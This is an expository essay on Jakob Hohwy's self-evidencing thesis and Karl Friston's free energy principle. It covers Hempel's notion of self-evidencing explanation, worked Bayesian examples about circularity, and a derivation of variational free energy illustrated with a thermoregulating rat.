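# Self-evidencing: the claim that agents gather evidence for their own existence

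## The claim that living things gather evidence for their own existence

Self-evidencing is an idea in the philosophy of mind and theoretical neuroscience, due mainly to Jakob Hohwy, a philosopher at Monash University. Hohwy holds that an organism is a model of its world. By perceiving and acting, the organism produces evidence for that model, and so for its own existence. The mathematics behind the idea comes from Karl Friston, a neuroscientist at University College London. His free energy principle is the claim that any self-organizing system that persists can be described as minimizing variational free energy, which roughly measures how improbable the system's sensory input is for a system of its kind.

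The claim is easiest to understand through body temperature. Most mammals keep their core near 37 °C. Above 45 °C the brain can suffer fatal injury, and below 27–29 °C the heart can fibrillate and breathing slows, according to Mota-Rojas, Titto and colleagues (2021), in *Physiological and Behavioral Mechanisms of Thermoregulation in Mammals*. A mammal in the cold shivers and narrows the blood vessels in its skin. It may also build a nest or huddle with others, and rats in a cold cage learn to press a button that turns on a heat lamp.

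Suppose a bystander takes the temperature of one of these rats to test the hypothesis that the cage holds a living rat. The hypothesis makes 37 °C likely and 29 °C very unlikely, so a reading of 37 °C supports it. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (Bruineberg, Rietveld and colleagues, 2018) makes the same point about people, for whom a reading of 29 °C or 41 °C would be very surprising and a sign that their life is in danger. The rat's shivering and button-pressing keep its temperature near 37 °C, as the hypothesis predicts. In that sense the rat produces evidence that a living rat exists, whether or not anyone takes its temperature.

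One reading is weak evidence, because a dead rat in a warm incubator would give the same one. The claim concerns all of an animal's sensory input, over time and in changing surroundings. Hohwy also identifies the hypothesis with the rat itself, whose body and nervous system embody the expectation of being at about 37 °C, though the bystander doesn't need this step.

### The basic terms

A generative model is a probability model of how hidden causes produce observations. It consists of a prior (how probable each cause is in advance) and a likelihood (how probable each observation is, given a cause). *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (2020) uses the example of an animal near a source of heat. The warmth on its skin is the observation, and the temperature of the source is the hidden cause, which the animal must infer from the warmth alone. The generative process is what actually produces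 the warmth, and the model can be wrong about it.

Prediction error is the gap between the input a model predicts and the input that arrives. Hohwy explains it with elementary statistics in *The self-evidencing brain*, the paper in which he introduced his claim. In his example, the model is the average of some samples, and its error is the sum of their squared distances from that average. The smaller the sum, the better the model will predict the next sample. An error matters less when the input is noisy, so a discrepancy of half a degree means less from a poor sensor than from a good one.

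Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to an observation. With natural logarithms, an observation with a probability of one half has a surprisal of about 0.7, and one with a probability of one in a thousand has a surprisal of about 6.9. Friston usually calls this "surprise", though it doesn't mean the feeling of being startled. Surprisal depends on the model, and therefore on the kind of animal. *The anticipating brain is not a scientist* gives the example of a whale, for which the deep sea has low surprisal and the shore has high surprisal, while the reverse is true for humans.

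Model evidence is the probability that a model gives to the observations, averaged over every hidden cause that might have produced them. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of this probability, so low surprisal means high model evidence. This sense of evidence is narrower than the everyday one, because it measures only how well a model fits the observations. The average is usually too hard to calculate, so Friston uses variational free energy, a computable quantity that is never lower than surprisal.

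An agent can reduce a prediction error by revising its model, which corresponds to perception, or by changing its sensory input, which corresponds to action. Hohwy compares these to the options of a scientist whose data do not fit a hypothesis, who can revise the hypothesis or intervene to get different data. A cold rat, for example, updates its estimate of the temperature in the cage and then presses the button. On Hohwy's account, the brain predicts the bodily sensations that the movement would bring, and reflexes fulfil the prediction by moving the limb. The brain computes no motor commands in this process, which is called active inference.

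If a rat responded to the cold by lowering its expected body temperature from 37 °C to 27 °C, its model would become accurate but its heart would start to fail. The rat can revise its expectations about its cage to fit its sensory input, but when its expectations concern its own body, it mostly has to change the input instead. In active inference, these expectations about the body are called prior preferences, which are outcomes the agent treats as probable in advance. They play the role that goals play in other theories. Bruineberg and colleagues make the stronger claim that only action can minimize the surprisal of observations, either by changing an animal's situation (moving into the shade) or by changing its body (sweating). Perception still matters because it helps the animal choose the right action, for example by locating the shade.

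All this assumes a boundary between the animal and everything else. Friston defines this boundary as a Markov blanket, a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside and outside of a system statistically independent. The engineering paper *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026) uses the usual version, in which the blanket consists of sensory states and control states. For the rat, these are roughly its receptors and muscles. The lamp affects the rat's brain only through the receptors. Someone who already knew the full state of the receptors and muscles would learn nothing more about the brain by looking at the lamp.

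### From Friston's sentence to Hohwy's book

Friston connected surprise and existence in 2010, in a sentence that Hohwy quotes: "minimizing surprise is the same as maximizing the sensory evidence for an agent's existence". Friston attached a condition, that we regard the agent as a model of its world. The condition matters because evidence for a model ordinarily bears on how good the model is, not on whether it exists. A weather model with high evidence, for example, forecasts well. Evidence for a model is evidence for an agent's existence only if the agent and the model are the same thing.

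The idea got its name from Hohwy's paper, published online in 2014 and in print in the journal *Noûs* in 2016. He took the term from the philosopher of science Carl Hempel, who had used it for explanations whose support depends on the event they explain. In the paper, Hohwy assumed rather than argued that reducing prediction error is all the brain does. He concluded that sensory input is indispensable evidence for the agent's existence, because the agent would not exist if the input it explains had not occurred. He used this conclusion mainly in an argument about where the mind stops and the world starts.

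Within a few years, Friston extended Hohwy's term from brains to all systems that exist. In *Am I Self-Conscious?* (2018), he writes that all such systems are self-evidencing, where to exist is to return repeatedly to the same characteristic states. A drop of oil in a cup of water exists in this sense because one can come back every three minutes and measure it, whereas a drop of ink disperses and leaves nothing to measure.

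Hohwy's book *The Self-Evidencing Agent* (2026) reverses the order of the paper. It starts from what it is for a thing to exist, rather than from a theory of the brain, and tries to derive the rest from there. The early chapters move from existence to free energy, then to active organisms, and then to how an agent controls the weight it gives to different signals. Hohwy then applies the idea to a series of philosophical topics: the accuracy of perception, rational decision, the self, free will and emotion, consciousness, and finally wisdom and meaning in life. He does not claim to solve all of these in their classic form. For instance, his discussion of consciousness does not try to solve the metaphysical mind–body problem.

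Hohwy thinks one idea can explain so much because of what he calls self-supervision. An animal has no teacher to give it the right answers, so it must learn by checking its own model against its own input, and it can assess free energy from those two things. Hohwy concludes that any theory of the mind that cannot be reconciled with self-evidencing will always rely on some unexplained outside help. This is a very strong claim, and he admits that he and others often make it "quite imperiously" and that his case is only as strong as each step of the argument. He replies to critics only in passing, and reports that they have not changed his mind.

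Hohwy recommends one critic to his readers, Kathryn Nave, whose book *A Drive to Survive* covers much of the same ground as his. In May 2026 the International Society for the Philosophy of the Sciences of the Mind held a symposium on the two books. The society's announcement presented them as opposite answers to the question of whether the free energy principle can illuminate the sort of beings we are. Hohwy thinks it can, while Nave argues from the enactivist tradition that it can't. Enactivists understand mind through a living body's dealings with its surroundings and are wary of inner models.

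### Which self is meant

By "self", Hohwy mainly means that the process runs in a circle, since a model explains an observation and the observation in turn supports that same model. The word is used as it is in "self-sealing". It does not mean a person's sense of who they are or imply that anyone is conscious.

Hohwy equates the whole model with the agent, reasoning that if the agent exists, it must be a self-evidencing model. This supplies the identity that Friston's condition required. The self in the everyday sense, or self-model, is only the part of the model that represents the causes of our observations that originate within us. For example, a rat might be getting warmer because of the lamp or because of its own shivering. The whole model includes both causes, while the self-model would include only the shivering.

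In *Conscious self-evidencing*, Hohwy says that self-evidencing cannot by itself make a system conscious, because it describes conscious and non-conscious systems alike. Friston contrasts a virus with a vegan. Both are self-evidencing, but only the vegan has a model of the future that includes the consequences of what she might do, and Friston looks for consciousness in models of this kind.

It is less clear how literally to take the claim that an agent is a model. In *The Physics of 'As If'*, a reply to a book by the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff, Friston says that a generative model, as he uses the term, is just a probability distribution. The activity inside a Markov blanket looks "as if" it were inference under such a model, by which he means a mathematical equivalence that allows several interpretations. Someone could accept that equivalence and still deny that a rat is a model of anything,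 just as an equation can describe the moon's orbit without the moon being an equation. Hohwy needs the literal reading, at least for agents like us, because otherwise the evidence supports a description of the rat, and the rat's existence is a separate fact.

### The high road and the low road

Researchers describe two roads to these ideas, and *Active Inference* (Parr, Pezzulo and Friston, 2022), a textbook, gives each a chapter. On the low road, as Hohwy describes it, researchers take phenomena one at a time and notice that the brain often seems to be predicting its input and correcting its prediction errors. The framework becomes more interesting as it explains more phenomena. It is an ordinary empirical hypothesis, and it could turn out that some species evolved this way of solving their problems and others did not.

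The high road starts from the question of what a self-organizing system needs in order to exist, and proceeds by conceptual analysis and mathematics. Hohwy compares the free energy principle to the principle of least action in physics. A given system, under a given description, either conforms to such a principle or does not, and observations do not confirm the principle by degrees. Experiments test what he calls process theories, which are accounts of how a particular system does what the principle describes. For example, Mota-Rojas and colleagues report that the preoptic area, a region at the base of the brain, contains neurons that fire faster as the local temperature rises and that help to regulate body heat. A process theory of the rat has to fit findings like this, and an experiment could overturn the theory.

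No thermometer reading, by contrast, could show that a rat that stays alive is failing to self-evidence. Hohwy accepts this, saying it would make no sense to claim that some organisms evolved self-evidencing to be fitter and others did not, since the notion is meant to describe any self-organizing thing that exists. He adds that the metaphor of the roads does not rank them, because both are supposed to lead to the same place, but his book takes the high road. He finds the empirical evidence promising but inconclusive. Even a good result for predictive coding in the cortex would do little to support his main argument, which has to be judged on its concepts and mathematics.

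### What the claim has to answer

The most obvious worry about this claim is that it is circular. If a model explains the same readings that support it, and the animal produced those readings through its own actions, they may give the model little or no support. Hohwy grants that self-evidencing "might appear perniciously circular" and devotes a chapter to the problem.

The claim may also be trivial. If to exist is to keep returning to one's characteristic states, and evidence is measured by how probable a state is for that very system, then "whatever exists gathers evidence for itself" seems only to restate the definition. Friston partly concedes this. In *Am I Self-Conscious?* he writes that his starting point "may sound trivially simple", though he thinks its implications are enormous, and in an interview on the Markov blanket he said that he gathers evidence of his own existence "almost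 by definition". Nave (2022), in *Every body's gotta eat*, the doctoral thesis that preceded her book, starts her criticism from the same point, that the free energy principle is put forward as a definition of existence.

If the oil drop and the rat are both self-evidencing, then self-evidencing alone doesn't explain what is special about the rat, which has to find food and warmth while the oil drop doesn't have to do anything. Either self-evidencing comes in kinds or degrees, or something else explains the difference.

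Philosophers disagree about what self-evidencing implies about minds. Hohwy thinks that a self-evidencing agent lives in "profound epistemic solitude": it is embedded in the world's causes but can only guess at them from what it senses. Nave and other enactivists see no need to posit such guessing to explain how an animal keeps itself warm.

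## Hempel's self-evidencing explanations and the charge of circularity

Carl Hempel introduced the term "self-evidencing" in 1965, in an argument about explanation and prediction. He thought that explaining an event means deducing it from laws of nature and particular facts, so anyone who had known those laws and facts beforehand could have predicted it. The philosopher Michael Scriven objected that we sometimes learn the explanatory facts only from the event. When a bridge collapses, engineers may rule out overloading and outside damage, and blame metal fatigue. Only the collapse shows that the fatigue was severe enough to bring the bridge down, so nobody could have used that fact to predict the collapse.

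Hempel replied that Scriven had found a limit on what people happen to know, and that this limit doesn't make the explanation a bad one. He called such explanations self-evidencing, meaning that the occurrence of the event is, in words Hohwy quotes, "an indispensable part of the only available evidential support" for one of the explanatory statements. One of Hempel's examples is the pattern of dark lines in a star's light. Astronomers explain the lines by the presence of elements such as hydrogen and calcium in the star's atmosphere, which absorb light at those wavelengths. The lines may be their only evidence that the calcium is there.

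Hempel argued that this isn't circular, though it looks circular. Someone who asks why the lines are there already accepts that they are there, so the explanation doesn't have to prove it. The statement that the lines exist is evidence for one of the explanation's premises, but it isn't part of the explanation. It would be circular to use the same reasoning to convince someone that the lines exist, because one of the premises depends on their existence.

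A self-evidencing explanation can still have little support. The star's lines strongly support the calcium hypothesis only because physicists have tested the relevant optics separately and know that such lines appear only when the element is present. Independent evidence may also turn up later. Hempel's example is a patient who develops skin cancer after intense ultraviolet radiation, though most people exposed to it do not. The doctor infers that this patient was unusually sensitive to radiation. At first the cancer is the only evidence for this, but someone might later invent a separate test for sensitivity.

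In *What Good Is an Explanation?*, the philosopher of science Peter Lipton gives the example of finding a teddy bear torn open on the living room floor and inferring that Rex has misbehaved again. Rex's behavior explains the mess, and the mess is the only direct evidence of that behavior. This is not viciously circular, because Rex caused the mess, while the mess gives Lipton a reason to believe that Rex misbehaved. The explanation would be circular only if explaining the mess meant giving someone a reason to believe that there was a mess. Lipton counts this as a point against that view of explanation and in favor of the view that explanations give causes.

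### The footprint in the snow

Hempel framed his idea in terms of laws and deductions. Hohwy applies it to inference to the best explanation, the practice of accepting the hypothesis that would, if true, best explain the evidence. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, treats this practice as an extension of self-evidencing explanation, in which observations support a hypothesis precisely because the hypothesis would explain them. He adds that the best explanation must also be good enough, since scientists sometimes reject every available explanation.

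Hohwy adapts an example from Lipton in which a householder looks out of the window and sees a footprint in the snow. She concludes that a burglar has been there, since that is the best explanation, and she can cite the footprint as her evidence. Hohwy calls this pattern an explanatory-evidentiary circle because the burglar hypothesis explains the footprint and the footprint is evidence for the hypothesis.

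Some invented numbers show how the support works. Suppose there have been break-ins nearby, and the householder thinks there was a 5% chance of a burglar last night. A burglar would leave a visible footprint 80% of the time. Without a burglar, a footprint would appear 1% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a burglar given the footprint is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.01) = 0.04 / 0.0495 ≈ 0.81.

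The footprint raises the probability of a burglar from 5% to 81%. The calculation is not circular, because it derives the posterior from the prior and the two likelihoods. The 80% is the probability of a footprint if there was a burglar, and it would be the same whether or not the householder believed there was one. Hohwy's statement that a hypothesis provides evidence for itself is a loose way of saying that an observation supports the hypothesis that predicts it.

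A critic could go further and say that explanation is redundant here, since the prior and the likelihoods already determine how probable a hypothesis is. Lipton takes this worry seriously, and thinks defenders of inference to the best explanation have to show that scientists really judge how probable an explanation is by how good it is. Hohwy is less worried, because he thinks this kind of inference fits Bayesian inference even more closely than Lipton supposed. For example, scientists prefer simple explanations, and some Bayesian methods penalize complicated hypotheses. But if "explaining" an observation means little more than making it probable, a great many things will count as self-evidencing.

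### When someone doubts the evidence

The circle becomes vicious when someone uses the conclusion to defend the evidence for it. Suppose a friend suggests that the mark in the snow is only a shadow. The householder might reply that a burglar was probably there, and that burglars leave footprints. If the probability of a burglar is 81%, the probability of a footprint is about 65%. But she got the 81% by assuming there was a footprint. Without that assumption, the probabilities of a burglar and of a footprint both go back to 5%.

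Hohwy illustrates the problem with a slightly different doubt, that hoaxers made the footprint to trick the householder into believing a burglar had been there. He describes this as a doubt about whether the evidence occurred, but the footprint exists even if hoaxers made it, so the hoax is more accurately a rival explanation. Still, he is right that the householder can't answer the doubt by appealing to her belief in the burglar.

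To see why, suppose she had given hoaxers a prior probability of 1%, and that they too would leave a footprint 80% of the time. Once she includes them, the probability of a burglar is about 70% instead of 81%, and the probability of hoaxers has risen from 1% to about 14%. A burglar is still five times as probable as hoaxers, just as before the footprint, because an observation that two hypotheses predict equally well can't favor one over the other.

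Other evidence can help the householder decide between a burglar and hoaxers. If a burglar would force the lock half the time and hoaxers only one time in a hundred, a forced lock would raise the odds in favor of a burglar from 5:1 to 250:1. Without such independent evidence, she can't answer the doubt. Hohwy concludes that an explanatory-evidentiary circle creates an evidentiary boundary. The footprint and the burglar hypothesis are on one side, and whatever made the footprint is on the other, where she can only infer it.

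The hoaxers also show how the best explanation can mislead someone who has overlooked a good rival. Philosophers call this the problem of the bad lot, and *There are No Bad Lots* (2024) describes it as perhaps the most common criticism of inference to the best explanation. It responds that people may make such an inference only when they have justified beliefs about all the easily available explanations. They therefore make it relatively late in an inquiry, when they already know a good deal about the subject.

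That solution would be awkward for Hohwy, who says that the brain's reduction of prediction error is essentially inference to the best explanation. A newborn's brain has to interpret its input long before it can survey the alternatives. Hohwy can reply that evolution has already shaped the brain's priors. But natural selection favors priors that help an animal survive and reproduce, and it isn't obvious that helping in this way makes them justified.

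### Hohwy's reply: accurate and self-serving

Hohwy applies the same pattern to the whole brain, with the brain's model in place of the burglar hypothesis and its sensory input in place of the footprint. His original paper covered perception, attention and action, and he has since extended the idea to decision-making. In *Self-evidencing agents* (2026), the summary of a talk, he says that perception, belief updating and decision-making are all abductive processes. Abduction is an older name for inference to the best explanation.

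The householder can check the lock, and she normally did not make the footprints in her garden. An agent produces much of its own input and has nothing outside that input to check, so the pattern that was harmless for the householder might be harmful for the agent. According to *Circularity*, a chapter on how evidence supports scientific claims, finding a circularity is "a starting point, not an endpoint", and a critic has to show what harm it does. A critic of Hohwy could say that the agent counts the same evidence twice, that it chooses or makes its own evidence, or that it has no independent evidence at all.

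In his 2026 book, Hohwy asks how such a seemingly circular process could lead to accurate beliefs, or help us get what we want. He replies that self-evidencing is pragmatic and self-serving but still helps an agent represent the world accurately. He wants a middle position "between never being wrong and always being wrong". For example, the rat in the cold cage has a self-serving model of the cage, in the sense that it has the model because it needs to stay warm. But if the model is wrong about which button turns on the lamp, the rat will stay cold.

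An accurate model may be one that fits the agent's observations or one that is right about what causes them. Free energy measures the first kind of accuracy, but Hohwy's reply depends on the second. In his earlier paper, Hohwy connected the two by arguing that a model with little prediction error carries more information about the causes of its input. This is plausible when different causes produce different inputs, as when only one of two buttons turns on a lamp, but it fails when different causes produce the same input, as when a burglar and a hoaxer leave the same footprint.

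Hohwy also limits what an accurate model has to get right. In *A metaphysics for predictive processing* (2025), he places structural realism "at the heart of self-evidencing". Structural realists hold that we can know how things are related, though perhaps not what they are like in themselves. By this standard, the rat needs to know that pressing the button leads to warmth, but not what a lamp is. This makes accuracy easier to achieve, though a model can still be wrong about the relations.

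### Counting the same evidence twice

If the householder took her 81% as a new prior and applied the same footprint to it again, the probability of a burglar would rise to 99.7%. By repeating this, she could become almost certain from one footprint. But Bayes' rule doesn't allow this. Once she knows about the footprint, its probability is 1 whether or not there was a burglar, so using it again changes nothing.

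On Hohwy's account, the brain reduces prediction error step by step and may go over the same input many times. This doesn't break the rule, because the brain doesn't treat the input as new evidence each time. At each step, it compares its current estimate with the same prior and the same input. If the process works, the estimate settles near the answer that Bayes' rule would give.

Learning raises a harder version of the problem. A brain builds its model from past input, so the model's fit to that input gives it little support. Lipton mentions a plausible argument that scientists should give more weight to data that a hypothesis predicted than to data they designed it to fit. By that standard, most of the support for the brain's model has to come from input that the brain hasn't yet used. Every new sensation can provide this support, because it can differ from what the model predicts. The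 charge of double counting therefore fails against any agent that keeps its old and new evidence apart, whether or not Hohwy is right about accuracy. Real brains might sometimes confuse the two, but only experiments could show that.

### Choosing and making evidence

In Hohwy's second version of the burglar story, a householder who already suspects a burglar goes to the window to look for the expected footprint. Her search is a fair test even though she is looking for confirmation, because she might instead find untouched snow, which would lower the probability of a burglar from 5% to about 1%. Weighted by how likely each result is, the two possible posteriors average exactly 5%, so she can't expect looking to make a burglar more probable. The search would be biased only if she looked out of several windows and ignored the ones where she saw nothing.

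Making evidence is different from looking for it. Suppose the householder presses her own boot into the snow. There will now be a footprint whether or not a burglar came, so it isn't evidence of a burglar, and the probability that one came stays at 5%. This seems to be a problem for Hohwy, since an animal's actions produce much of the evidence that is supposed to support its own existence.

The householder's print is, however, excellent evidence that she was in the garden. Similarly, a bystander who reads the rat's temperature as 37 °C learns little about how cold the cage is, but a good deal about whether the rat is alive. Someone who lifts a 100 kg weight produces good evidence that they can lift 100 kg, and it would be odd to dismiss this evidence because they produced it themselves. So the charge doesn't undermine the claim that an agent produces evidence of its own existence.

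The charge of circularity is a stronger objection to the claim about accuracy. Consider a man who believes that any dog he approaches will bite him, so he crosses the street whenever he sees one. His walks go as he expects, so his model fits his observations well, but his belief about dogs stays inaccurate because it leads him to avoid the encounters that could correct it. An agent that corrupted its own sensory input would be a more extreme case. Hohwy's middle position allows for such mistakes, since it doesn't require agents to be right about everything, but this means his reply works only for beliefs that an agent's actions put to the test.

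### Having no independent evidence

Hempel's astronomers could rely on optics that other people had tested, and the householder could examine the lock. A brain can't check its input as a whole in this way, because any further check would only give it more input. Hohwy accepts this, saying that once we consider all of our sensory input together, independent evidence would require us "to crawl outside of our own brains".

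One response is that a source can sometimes support its own reliability. Barnett (2013), in *What's the matter with epistemic circularity?*, considers a person whose reliability is in question and who vouches for themselves. We shouldn't accept this, but arguably we shouldn't accept what they say about anything else either. Barnett defends, with qualifications, the view that nothing is especially wrong with consulting a source about itself. If this applies to the senses, the important question is whether we have a reason to distrust them. The mere fact that we can check the senses only by using them wouldn't be such a reason.

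The senses can also check one another. A rat that thinks the lamp is on because it sees a reflection will find that its skin is still cold. A model that fits sight, touch and body temperature over a long period has passed many tests that it could have failed. This supports Hohwy's reply in cases of ordinary error and partial deception.

It doesn't help against a deceiver who could fake all of the input at once. Such a deceiver would make every observation exactly as probable as the real world makes it, so no observation could change the odds between the deceiver and the real world, just as the footprint couldn't change the odds between burglar and hoaxers. All an agent can do is assume from the start that such deception is very improbable. Hohwy writes of a "modest optimism", a belief that the world allows our self-evidencing. In Bayesian terms, this optimism looks like a prior that the agent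 could not have learned from its evidence.

Novoa Toledo (2017), reviewing *The Self-Evidencing Brain*, objects that Hohwy concedes too much to the sceptic. Novoa Toledo argues that as long as the world is causally linked to the brain, the facts closely supervise our representations and we have no reason to fear scepticism. Hohwy partly agrees, and says in the same paper that a system that minimizes prediction error is "supervised directly by the truth". But a causal link shows at most that our beliefs can be accurate. The hoaxers' footprint is also causally linked to the householder's belief, and that belief is false. Hohwy concedes that we can't rule out the sceptic's alternative.

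Lipton gives two reasons for caution about the argument that a scientific theory's success would be a miracle if the theory were false. The argument uses inference to the best explanation to justify inference to the best explanation, and rival theories that make the same predictions could explain the success equally well. Both reasons also apply to the similar argument that an agent's predictions could hardly succeed so often if its model were badly wrong. However, Lipton also points out that Hume's problem, the problem of justifying any inference from past observations, would make the success of other methods equally mysterious, so in this respect a self-evidencing agent is no worse off than a scientist.

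### From evidence for a model to evidence that an agent exists

So far the footprint has been evidence for a hypothesis, but it can also be evidence for or against a whole model. That depends on how probable the model made the footprint, averaged over burglars and every other cause. Before anyone mentioned hoaxers, the householder's model gave the footprint a probability of about 5%. Suppose her neighbor knows that the postman often walks across the householder's lawn, and so gave it 30%. The footprint then favors the neighbor's model by about six to one. It counts against the householder's model as a whole, even though it makes a burglar much more probable within that model.

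Hohwy distinguishes hypotheses from models in a footnote and says that inference shapes the hypotheses so that they give evidence for the model. But explaining the footprint after the event doesn't change how probable the model had made it. The householder, like any agent, can improve her model so that it predicts the next observation better, or she can act so that the next observation is one her model predicts.

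The claim that the agent exists is different again. A weather model exists whether its forecasts are good or bad. Even if the agent is its model, as Friston and Hohwy hold, "this model fits its input" and "this model exists" are separate claims.

From the rat's own point of view, any input would show that it exists. Feeling dangerously cold would show this just as well as feeling warm, so the rat would have no reason to prefer unsurprising input and nothing to maximize. A bystander's evidence that the rat is alive can be stronger or weaker, but it supports the bystander's hypothesis about the rat. It supports the rat's own model only to the extent that the two expect the same temperatures.

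Hohwy's step from the model to the agent is reasonable only with the added premise that the agent must fit its input in order to last. This is true of a rat, which will soon die if its body temperature stays far from what its model predicts, just as a weak bridge will probably fall. If the rat's input continues to match its model, this is evidence that the rat will go on existing. The premise is false of a weather model, which lasts as long as someone keeps the file, even if its predictions are wrong.

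Hohwy opens his book with a definition of self-evidencing that includes the premise, since it requires that a model "exists because it is used to explain what is observed". Hempel's explanations have no such requirement. The star's calcium would exist even if astronomers had never used it to explain dark lines. To justify the premise, Hohwy needs to explain how a living thing's survival depends on how well its model fits its input.

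## How staying alive is translated into maximizing model evidence

Friston starts with a system that has survived and works back to the model by deriving what must be true of such a system. He does not start with a brain that fits its input well and show that the animal will survive. Some steps in the derivation are mathematics, some are assumptions about living things, and some are interpretation.

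### From lasting to low surprisal

A system's state is everything one would need to know to describe it at a given moment. For a rat, this includes its temperature, its blood sugar and the activity of its nerves. Friston (2019), in *A Free Energy Principle for a Particular Physics*, assumes that states change according to the equation

dx/dt = f(x) + ω

Here x is the state, f(x) is the direction and speed at which x would change without disturbances, and ω is random disturbances. Shivering is part of f(x) because cold reliably causes it, while small chance variations in heat loss are part of ω.

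The argument depends most on its next assumption. Friston holds that a thing exists by returning to its characteristic states, and he assumes that the share of time it spends in each state becomes stable over a long period. These shares form a probability distribution called the nonequilibrium steady-state density. The distribution is steady even though the states themselves keep changing, and it is "nonequilibrium" because energy keeps flowing between the system and its surroundings. A live rat burns food to stay at 37 °C, whereas a dead one cools to room temperature and stays there. The assumption is strictly false of rats, because they grow, age and die, but it may be a good approximation for a stretch of adult life. Here Nave objects to defining an organism by the stability of a fixed set of variables.

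The distribution determines the surprisal of each state. Suppose a rat's temperature is normal 90% of the time, slightly off 9% of the time and far off 1% of the time. The surprisals are about 0.11, 2.41 and 4.61. Their average, weighted by how often each state occurs, is 0.36. This average is the entropy of the distribution, which measures how spread out it is. A body that spent a third of its time in each range would have an entropy of 1.10. Saying that the rat keeps to a few states therefore means the same as saying that its average surprisal is low.

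A steady distribution also limits how the system can move. Random disturbances would spread the rat's temperature over an ever wider range if nothing opposed them, so f(x) must counteract them just enough to keep the distribution the same. Under some further conditions on the noise, f(x) splits into two parts. One moves the system towards more probable states, and so reduces surprisal. The other, which physicists call solenoidal flow, circulates among states of equal probability, and Friston associates it with biological rhythms such as breathing.

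None of this explains how a rat stays warm. It follows only that something, such as shivering, must be opposing the disturbances.

### From a record of states to a model

So far, the distribution only records where the system has been. To interpret it as a model, Friston divides the states into internal, external, sensory and active ones, and assumes that the sensory and active states form a Markov blanket. The distribution then gives the probability of each combination of external and sensory states. A generative model has the same mathematical form, because it gives a probability to each combination of cause and observation. In *Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, Friston, Da Costa and Parr (2020) therefore take the steady-state distribution to be the generative model. Surprisal then becomes negative log model evidence, so a system that tends towards its usual states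 is maximizing the evidence for its model. They call this self-evidencing, after Hohwy.

Treating the statistics of an animal's states as the animal's own model is an interpretation. Suppose a physiologist records for a month how often a rat's body is warm and how often its temperature receptors fire. The resulting table of frequencies describes the rat. Renaming the table "the rat's model" changes none of the numbers, but it reinterprets what usually happens to the rat as what the rat expects.

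Friston supports the new name with a further argument. Each state of the blanket has a corresponding average internal state and a probability distribution over external states. If different blanket states always have different average internal states, each average internal state can be paired with one distribution over external states. For example, a certain pattern of firing in the receptors might go with a certain average pattern of brain activity and a two-thirds probability that the body is cold. One can then say that the brain activity encodes the belief that the body is probably cold. The pairing follows mathematically from the assumption about different blanket states, but calling it a belief is again an interpretation.

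In *On Bayesian Mechanics*, Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022) use "belief" to mean only a probability distribution, and they deny that the free energy principle is a claim about what things really are. Their reading is weaker than the literal one Hohwy needs.

### Why free energy is never below surprisal

Friston uses free energy because surprisal is usually too hard to calculate. Let s be the hidden cause, o the observation, p the model, and q(s) the agent's current belief about the cause. The free energy is

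F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s, o)]

where the sum runs over the possible causes. Since p(s, o) = p(s|o) p(o), this splits into

F = Σ q(s) ln [q(s) / p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The sum that remains is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the belief q(s) is from the exact Bayesian posterior p(s|o). So

F = KL[q(s) || p(s|o)] − ln p(o)

The last term, −ln p(o), is the surprisal. The KL divergence can't be negative, because ln x is never greater than x − 1. Applying this to each term gives

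−KL = Σ q(s) ln [p(s|o) / q(s)] ≤ Σ p(s|o) − Σ q(s) = 1 − 1 = 0

Free energy is therefore never below surprisal, and it equals surprisal only when the belief matches the posterior. This follows from the mathematics alone, so it holds for any model and any observation, whether or not a living thing is involved.

The formula also splits in another way:

F = KL[q(s) || p(s)] − Σ q(s) ln p(o|s)

The first term, complexity, measures how far the belief has moved from the prior, and the second, accuracy, measures how well the belief predicts the observation. An agent can calculate both without knowing the posterior, so it can look for the belief with the lowest free energy by trial and adjustment. Friston and colleagues credit the physicist Richard Feynman with this way of turning a sum that is too hard to calculate into a feasible search. Machine-learning engineers use the same quantity with the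 sign reversed and call it the evidence lower bound.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A rat's body is either warm or cold, and an internal sensor gives a high or a low reading. In the rat's model, the probability of being warm is 0.9. The probability of a high reading is 0.95 if the body is warm and 0.1 if it is cold.

Now the sensor gives a low reading. The probability of this reading is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.135, so its surprisal is about 2.00 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The table shows how free energy depends on what the rat then believes and does.

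| Reading | Belief that the body is warm | Surprisal | KL divergence | Free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.90 (keeps its prior belief) | 2.00 | 0.70 | 2.71 |
| Low | 0 (becomes certain it is cold) | 2.00 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| Low | 0.33 (revises by Bayes' rule) | 2.00 | 0 | 2.00 |
| High, after the rat acts | 0.99 (revises by Bayes' rule) | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 |

If the rat ignores the reading, its free energy is 2.71. If it overreacts and becomes certain that it is cold, its free energy is 2.41. The best belief is the Bayesian one, a one-third probability of being warm. It has a complexity of 0.93, but it predicts the reading much better than the prior did. No belief can bring free energy below 2.00, because the reading has already arrived and its probability under the model is fixed.

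To lower the surprisal, the rat has to get a different reading. If it turns on the heat lamp and the sensor then reads high, the surprisal falls to 0.15. The rat also has to update its belief, because if it kept its one-third belief after the high reading, its free energy would be 2.49, higher than before it acted.

The example also shows that surprising readings and dangerous states don't have to coincide. Suppose the sensor broke and read high 86.5% of the time whether the rat was warm or cold. A low reading would still have a surprisal of 2.00, but it would no longer be evidence that the rat was cold. Low surprisal is a sign of safety only if the senses track the state of the body. This is a reasonable assumption about healthy animals, but it doesn't follow from the mathematics of free energy.

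Hohwy needed a reason to think that an agent must fit its input to last, and the derivation gives him part of one. If a rat lasts, its average surprisal is low, so a rat whose surprisal stays high will not last as the kind of thing it was. But the derivation doesn't show that the rat lasts because its model fits. To show that, Hohwy would need a process theory that explains how the model guides what the rat does.

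### Which systems meet the conditions

In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle* (2020), Biehl, Pollock and Kanai reconstructed the argument of a 2013 paper by Friston and concluded that three of its six steps fail.

One problem is that Friston had described the Markov blanket in two ways, as if they were equivalent. In one, internal and external states don't influence each other directly, and in the other, they are statistically independent once the blanket is known. Biehl and colleagues proved that neither implies the other. One of their counterexamples has one internal, one external, one sensory and one active variable. The internal and external variables don't influence each other directly, but they are still correlated when the sensory and active variables, which make up the blanket, are known.

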